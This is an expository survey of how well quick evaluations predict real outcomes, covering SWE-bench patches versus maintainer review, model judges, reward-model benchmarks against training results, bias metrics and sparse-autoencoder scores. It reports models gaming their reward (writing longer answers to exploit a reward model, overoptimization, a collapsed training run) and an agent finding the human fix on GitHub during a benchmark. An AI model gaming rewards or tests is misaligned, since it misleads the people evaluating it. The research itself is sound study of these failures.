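Programming is a good field for comparing quick automatic judgements with slower human ones of the same work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source software projects. A model gets the code as it was before the fix and writes a patch. Automatic tests then check whether the patch solves the problem and leaves the rest of the program working. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about documentation, style and how easy the code will be to maintain.

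METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first compared passing tests with practical usefulness in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 issues from two large software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge (add to the project). Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. The staff estimated that those four would need 26 minutes of further work on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human fixes. Four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if maintainers accepted half of such patches, they would reject four in a row one time in 16.

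A model can also find leaked answers without having trained on them. In several runs, the agent found the human fix on the code-sharing site GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a later, larger study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the SWE-bench issues. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years ago, and would have merged only 68% of them.

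The five models passed the automatic tests on an average of 56% of the issues, calculated from METR's counts, and maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%. Maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR divides the acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, which leaves a gap of 24 percentage points between the automatic score and the maintainers' judgement.

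The gap between the automatic score and the acceptance rate varied between models, so it matters even to someone who only wants to know which model is better. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet METR found almost no improvement in the share of patches that maintainers would accept. Most of the progress was in patches that went from failing the tests to passing them but failing on code quality. Across all five models, the automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate. That estimate is uncertain, and it falls to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that led the field when they came out.

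METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request check one solution, so they may fail another that works equally well. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found wrongly rejected patches for only one of 27 issues. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. When models score near the top of the scale, differences of a few points may depend mostly on these tasks.

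### Does accepted code save time?

Even a maintainer's acceptance is only a proxy for how useful a change is. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents in popular projects, along with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The original agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, so some of the extra fixes may have taken people little time. Agents and people may also have worked on different kinds of change, which could explain some of the difference.

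METR had earlier measured time directly in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. Between February and June 2025, using AI tools made them 20% slower. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a model could do fairly well on the benchmark without saving these developers time.

By 2026 the tools had improved and the experiment had become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed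 developers up, probably by more than the raw data show, but that the method is no longer reliable. Researchers therefore can't use it to check whether quick tests predict how useful models are in practice.

### When a model does the marking

Many tasks have no automatic test, and paid human judges are slow, so researchers often use another language model to judge the results. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of the benchmarks used a model as a judge for at least part of the scoring.

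Model judges can be as consistent as people when the question is clear. Barnett used a model to judge whether a later change fixed an earlier one. The model's agreement with the human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.78) was about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.77).

A model that judges one set of material well may do worse on another. In Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues' *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled exam questions by whether answering them requires knowledge of a particular culture. It matched the human labels for 90.6% of questions written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, but only 73.3% of questions from an international collection, even though the researchers had refined its instructions on other questions from that collection.

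Models do much worse when the judgement requires research experience. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. To make the labels dependable, the researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the test included only strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would match the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time.

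The test has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The model clearly did worse than the estimate for experts and may have done no better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, the order of the models means little, but there is no sign that newer models are better at this task. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, with conference reviewers' scores as labels. The larger sample reduces the sampling error, but the labels didn't come from a discussion like the one behind TASTE.

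An overall agreement rate can also hide a judge's preference for a certain length or style. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one model's are longer, and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. Over 1,000 comparisons, the wordier model wins by about 600 to 400, far more than chance would explain. Adding more comparisons wouldn't remove the preference, and a developer could exploit it by making the model write more. An evaluator could detect it by checking whether the judge still prefers the same model when both answers are about equally long.

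### The same models keep winning

Despite all these problems, benchmarks agree surprisingly often. Models that do well on one usually do well on others, and their ranking can stay the same even when all the questions are replaced. This agreement is the best argument for quick tests, because unrelated mistakes in different benchmarks would not produce the same ranking.

Thellmann and colleagues examined this agreement using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. Developers often translate it from English to test models in other languages. The researchers used 29 models to compare translated versions with seven sets of questions written in the local language. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

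| Questions written in the local language | τ | Pairs in the same order | Variation explained by adding MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 95% | 12.8 points |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 94% | 2.4 |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 94% | 7.6 |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.85 | 93% | 4.1 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 91% | 0.9 |
| Estonian exams (a smaller set) | 0.72 | 86% | 5.9 |
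| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 76% | 3.5 |

On the first three sets in the table, the same five models ranked highest on both tests, even though the sets have different authors and questions from MMLU. A developer who used the translated test to find the strongest models would have lost very little.

The last column shows how much of this agreement is specific to MMLU. Thellmann and colleagues first predicted the scores on each local test from a model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation between models they could explain. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading score already explained 95.4% of the variation, so MMLU could add very little, however closely the rankings agreed.

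Adding MMLU reliably improved prediction for four of the seven sets. The evidence was weaker for the Danish tests and the smaller Estonian set, where the result depended on the choice of model families. The improvement wasn't statistically significant for the set on facts about Sweden. That set was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its lower agreement may come partly from the format.

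Much of the agreement between benchmarks therefore seems to reflect the models' general strength. This helps in choosing a model, since a generally stronger one is a sensible first choice for most jobs. But the agreement doesn't show that a test with "reasoning" in its name measures reasoning in particular, because a test of something else might rank the same models in nearly the same order.

The 29 models also ranged from under 1.7 billion parameters to over 70 billion. The correlations would probably be lower among only the best few, because those models are closer in ability, so the specific skill and the choice of test would matter more. Even across the full range, someone who chose between two of the 29 by their translated MMLU scores would pick the one that knows less about Swedish public figures roughly a quarter of the time.

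## Does a reward model's test score predict the quality of the model trained with it?

A language model that scores finished answers badly misleads the people who read the scores. A reward model's mistakes also affect another model, because developers use the reward model's scores to train it.

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts with pairs of answers, and people or another model choose the better answer in each pair. The reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*. Its scores for two answers imply a probability that answer 1 is the preferred one:

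P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the language model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely, and the whole process repeats for hundreds of steps. Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

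Reward models can be tested quickly by measuring their accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. A slower test is to train a language model with the reward model and evaluate the result.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared a quick test with both uses. The test has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, maths, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a model ranked each good-bad pair correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would score the good answer highest only 73% of the time.

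For best-of-N, they used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers that one language model had written to each question from seven other tests. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the performance of the chosen answers. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. But the benchmark should work well here, because choosing one answer from four is nearly the same task as choosing one from 16, and both depend only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

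The results for reinforcement learning were less clear. Malik and colleagues used 17 different reward models to train the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but decent ones with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models that performed about equally well. These models roughly matched the 60.3 that a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), had reached by training directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

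That plateau held only when the reward model matched the language model. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different starting models or when the reward model was trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models brought little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with a high-scoring model's recipe rather than download that model.

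They also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so a language model that improved and then got much worse would still have received a good score.

### What happens when training goes too far

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI had measured this rise and fall in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored its answers with the large one, treating this "gold" score as the true reward.

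The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the language model's answer probabilities had moved from where they started, using a quantity called KL divergence. With *d* as its square root, the gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

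The fitted number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, *d*² is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and falls beyond that. Choosing the best of 16 answers gets 79% of the peak score and stops well before the decline. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the model produced by the last. This probably helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-16 results better than training results.

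Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original language model worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) later used the same set-up and found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

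Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their sizes. A quick test would be enough if that were true in general, but their reward models shared a design and learned from the same source of labels. Experiments with a gold model also can't show what happens when the labels fail to reflect what people want.

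### Similar accuracy, opposite results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They used each one to train the language model Qwen3-8B with the same set-up.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
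| Correct choices with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Language model trained with it | Improved | Collapsed |

The reward that the language model earned rose steadily in both cases, so it gave no warning of the collapse.

Lai and colleagues think the difference comes from why a reward model scores one answer above another. In their example, someone is upset about a presentation that went badly, and the better of two answers is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points. A reward model that scores the better answer higher because of the bullet points gets the pair right, but training with that reward model may produce bullet points instead of sympathy.

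Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reason for it is also right. Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, judges the reasons by comparing them with reference explanations. The table shows how ordinary accuracy and the stricter score correlate with the average performance of the trained language models. The paper gives final scores for all of these models except the one trained with RRM-32B, and the columns without RRM-32B use those six scores.

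| Benchmark | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, all | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Most of the stricter score's advantage comes from one reward model. Ordinary accuracy was a reasonable guide to the other six. That miss still matters, because a developer most needs a test to catch the reward model that will ruin a training run. But one collapse is weak evidence that a reward model's reasons matter in general. Training Qwen3-14B to choose correctly, regardless of its reasons, lowered its stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the language model trained with it did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1).

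*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on training its own models, compares four reward models that Nvidia built. They had 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench. Nvidia trained the same language model with each and evaluated the results on ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to difficult prompts. The language model trained with the smallest reward model exploited it by writing longer answers to get a higher reward. That language model's ArenaHard score was substantially lower after an adjustment for style.

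The report concludes that a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily lead to a better model after training, and suggests that differences between scores above 90 mean little. Still, of these four reward models, the 72-billion-parameter one had the highest RewardBench score and also led to the best style-adjusted ArenaHard result, so choosing by RewardBench would have lost nothing on that measure.

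Even this reward model had a weakness that its overall score didn't reflect. After training with it, an 8-billion-parameter language model gained 18.2 points on ArenaHard but lost 20.8 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow exact instructions such as word limits. Nvidia attributes the loss partly to a conflict between those instructions and the qualities people prefer. A further round of training with an automatic checker brought the IFEval score back up. The checker alone would give full marks to a terrible summary of the right length, so Nvidia combined it with the reward model when training this model.

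The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a better model through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy produced models that performed differently.

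### Why the right order isn't enough

Accuracy measures whether answers are in the right order, but training also depends on how far apart their rewards are and how often the language model writes each one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. At each moment, training pushes that number up or down by:

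push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

If a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers that the language model is likely to write, each training step changes the language model very little, so it learns very slowly even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

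They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained several reward models on different mixes of answers from the language model and from other models. They also made one that ranked answers perfectly, by squeezing the true rewards closer together. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

| Reward model | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on its own language model's answers | Variance of rewards |
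|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's answers | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Trained half on each | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| True reward, squeezed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Training with the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training with one imperfect reward model worked better than training with the true reward itself. Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation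 with the gain, at 0.94.

High variance can also be harmful. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in the score it assigned, but it was too inaccurate for these gains to carry over to the true reward. The best of four public reward models also differed between language models, so no single ranking could have been right for every language model.

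### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

The same formula shows why some errors do more harm than others. An error on an answer that the language model almost never writes has little effect, because the push is multiplied by that answer's tiny probability. An error on an answer whose reward is below average is usually harmless too, since training already makes that answer less likely. Shang and colleagues call these errors benign. A high reward for a bad answer can do harm, and so can a middling reward if the language model writes the bad answer often.

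An error in the reward model can even help. Suppose a language model usually writes a bad answer, sometimes a mediocre one and very rarely the best one. The table shows the pushes with the true rewards, and with an error that lowers the mediocre answer's reward to the bad one's.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push | Reward with error | Push with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.020 |
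| Mediocre | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.160 | −1 | −0.002 |
| Bad | 0.89 | −1 | −0.178 | −1 | −0.018 |

Training with the true rewards pushes the mediocre answer up about nine times as hard as the best one. As the model gives the mediocre answer more often, the average reward approaches 0.8, leaving the best answer only a small advantage. Training with the error pushes up only the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the true rewards can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

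Something similar happened when a real language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following just one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both. In other cases, half marks worked better.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the reward model scores every worse answer below the average score of the answers the language model currently writes. If that average is 0.5, for example, the reward model can score a good answer at 0.1 and a bad one at 0.3 without penalty. The measure requires sample answers from the language model, but generating them takes little compute compared with training.

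Shang and colleagues tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy and led to a smaller selection loss. But its correlations with the gains stayed below 0.4, and they acknowledge that some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. Giving more weight to answers that the language model was likely to write didn't consistently help.

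### Benchmarks checked against training

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared benchmark scores with people's ratings of the language models after training, which is close to what developers want to know. However, Lai and colleagues point out that it trained those models with DPO on a fixed set of answers. This gives a language model less chance to exploit a reward model's mistakes than reinforcement learning does, because in reinforcement learning the language model keeps generating new answers.

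*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs has two generally good answers, but only one meets that user's needs. The best reward model picked that answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

They compared test scores with the results of best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning, using a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. A larger model judged the answers against each user's list of needs. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and the results.

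| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

These correlations are too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will affect training. They come from only six reward models, and with six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The reported confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, not for how well accuracy predicts training results. The benchmark also had an advantage over the other two, because the trained models answered its questions and the judge used the same lists of needs that had defined its good and bad answers.

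## Do scores computed from a model's internals predict bias or usefulness?

Word-similarity tests scored the vectors inside a system without running the system. Researchers also score a model's internals in this way to measure the social prejudices the model has picked up and to judge tools that are supposed to make its workings understandable.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Word vectors pick up stereotypes from their training text. The usual measure of this is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It uses four lists of words. Two name the things to compare, such as career words (X) and family words (Y), and two name the groups, such as male words (A) and female words (B). For each word *w* in X and Y, the test calculates how much closer it is to the male words than to the female ones:

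s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The score, called an effect size, is the gap between the two lists, divided by the standard deviation of s over all their words:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / sd of s over X and Y

Here is an example with two words per list and invented cosines:

| Word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
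|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| business | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| home | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| wedding | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

The career words average 0.15 and the family words −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.135, so d is 0.25/0.135, or 1.86, out of a maximum of 2. If every number in the last column were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.86, because the standard deviation would shrink too. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, so very small differences in cosine can produce a high one.

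Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists had measured in people. Other researchers then used the test to check whether they had removed bias from an embedding. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers from 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no study that had checked whether a better score made applications fairer.

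### Biased vectors and biased applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran that check on two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* is the physician. A system is biased if it does better on such sentences than on versions that reverse the stereotype, here by changing *he* to *she*. The second was detecting hate speech on Twitter, and there they compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups. They measured gaps in precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) and in recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

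To get embeddings with different amounts of bias, they removed either stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text. They also used Attract-Repel, the method that had used a dictionary to raise SimLex-999 scores, to pull *she* towards *analyst* and away from *housekeeper*, or the reverse. They did this for skip-gram and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its spelling.

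WEAT correlated moderately and positively with bias in coreference for the skip-gram vectors, but not significantly for the fastText vectors. In English hate speech detection, WEAT had no overall relationship with the recall gap. The gap rose with WEAT among vectors adjusted after training, but fell as WEAT rose among vectors trained on altered text. For Spanish hate speech against women or migrants, no positive correlation held across all the vectors.

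The application's results also depended on which unadjusted vectors it used. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with skip-gram vectors it was 4 points lower.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures in this comparison covered different biases. For instance, one WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference sentences are about physicians and secretaries. Katô and Miyao instead took the test words from the application's data and compared 45 embeddings. The ranges below cover skip-gram and fastText, and gaps in precision, recall and F1.

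| Application | WEAT with matched words (ρ) | WEAT with standard words (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The coreference result is the clearest evidence that a bias score can predict behaviour, but the embeddings changed between the columns along with the test words. For the matched comparison, Katô and Miyao also used the coreference words to make the embeddings more or less biased, so those embeddings differed mainly in the association that the sentences test. The correlation would probably be lower among embeddings that differ in many ways.

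Matching the words made little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hateful, so a detector has to use more than the associations of single words. They also warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT, even where the two correlate. When the WEAT score was 0, the F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on the stereotypical sentences, so a developer who relied on WEAT alone would have missed the remaining bias.

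### Bias tests for language models

Newer models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so researchers adapted the test. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from adapted tests with biased behaviour in 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Few of the correlations were significantly positive.

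Matching the kind of bias also helped here, but unevenly. When Cao and colleagues replaced pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, the correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation for race stayed at 0.41. The 0.91 is the highest of 12 correlations with the new words, and it comes from at most 12 models because the other models weren't suited to generating text.

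The measures of behaviour were also unstable. In a small trial with GPT-2, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random raised the share of sentences classed as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. A measure that changes this much with a setting unrelated to the model's vectors can't correlate strongly with a score computed from those vectors. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that the quick scores don't agree well with each other either, and that results changed with the sentence templates and with how the vectors were extracted.

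In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues asked whether short artificial tests, which they call "trick tests", predict bias in realistic use. One such test gives a model the words "accountant is" and compares how probable male and female words are as the next word. To measure bias in realistic use, they had seven models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. They counted how often that person was a man or a woman.

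They used three measures of bias for both kinds of test. Skew is the average lean towards men over all occupations, and neutrality is the average distance from an even split. A model that made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman could have no skew but the worst possible neutrality. The third measure is how closely the results follow real occupational stereotypes.

Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons. Picking a model at random would find the least biased one in three of the nine on average. Nine comparisons of the same three models are weak evidence, although the four PaLM models showed a similar pattern. The least biased model also varied among the realistic tasks. If a model's bias depends on whether it is writing bedtime stories or language exercises, no single score can predict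 its bias in both.

More recent work has found links under some conditions. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites weak or negligible correlations in studies where developers fine-tuned the model, and stronger ones in studies where they only gave it instructions or had it summarise texts. This makes sense, since fine-tuning changes the model's parameters after the bias test and instructions don't. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after instructing the models, and found that biases in the original model can carry over. Using the same measure both times makes the early score close to a sample of the later behaviour.

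*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) calculates the same effect size for models that link images with text. "Downstream performance" here means how well the models perform ordinary tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that the score predicts unfair treatment.

The positive results are of limited use to a developer. WEAT predicted bias in coreference when its words came from the coreference test, but a developer who has those words also has the test's sentences and can use them to test the application directly.

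### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the list as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it will stand for one concept, such as French text.

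Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations, and h records how strongly each feature is active. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so most features are off. The columns of W_D are the feature directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that sum.

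The usual quick scores, reconstruction error and the average number of active features, also come from these two goals. A related score measures how much of the language model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Suppose the model's loss is 2 with its real activations, 10 with the activations set to zero, and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%, of the loss.

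Good scores don't guarantee understandable features. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one active at a time. It could use a separate feature for each list of activations it was given, which would explain nothing.

Optimizing for sparsity can also make a feature less useful. A text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by letting "pig" cover both, so that "mammal" responds to every mammal except pigs. This improves the sparsity score, but anyone who uses the "mammal" feature to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

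### Better reconstruction, mixed results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. One design, Matryoshka, reconstructed activations slightly less well than some others at the same sparsity, but at the usual levels of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures. These included how well single features matched labelled concepts and how rarely broad features had gaps like the one for pigs. In Matryoshka training, smaller sets of features within the full set must each reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages the autoencoder to keep broad concepts.

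Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction, but for most designs it made the gaps in broad features worse. Choosing the number of features by reconstruction error would be the same kind of mistake as choosing a tagger's context window by WordSim-353.

These comparisons rank autoencoders against each other, so even the best one may be worse than a simpler tool. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simple baselines beat autoencoders on several of their tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a direct test by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in which logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, detected concepts in a model's activations better than autoencoder features did. This held when examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the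 training data. Chanin also cites work in which ordinary instructions steered a model's behaviour better than autoencoder features did.

Some developers still rely mainly on the quick scores. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a new collection of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models by sparsity, reconstruction and recovered performance. It added one practical test of whether features could make a model refuse requests, and counted any answer with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

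### The same autoencoder, scored five times

Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its measures in May 2026. Chanin first scored one finished autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random choices made during scoring. The last column shows how far apart the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | What it tests | Average score | Gap needed |
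|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether five features can identify a labelled concept (5 datasets) | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a feature is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Whether changing features alters one fact about a city and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
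| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing 10 features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing 50 features for one class harms only that class's classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

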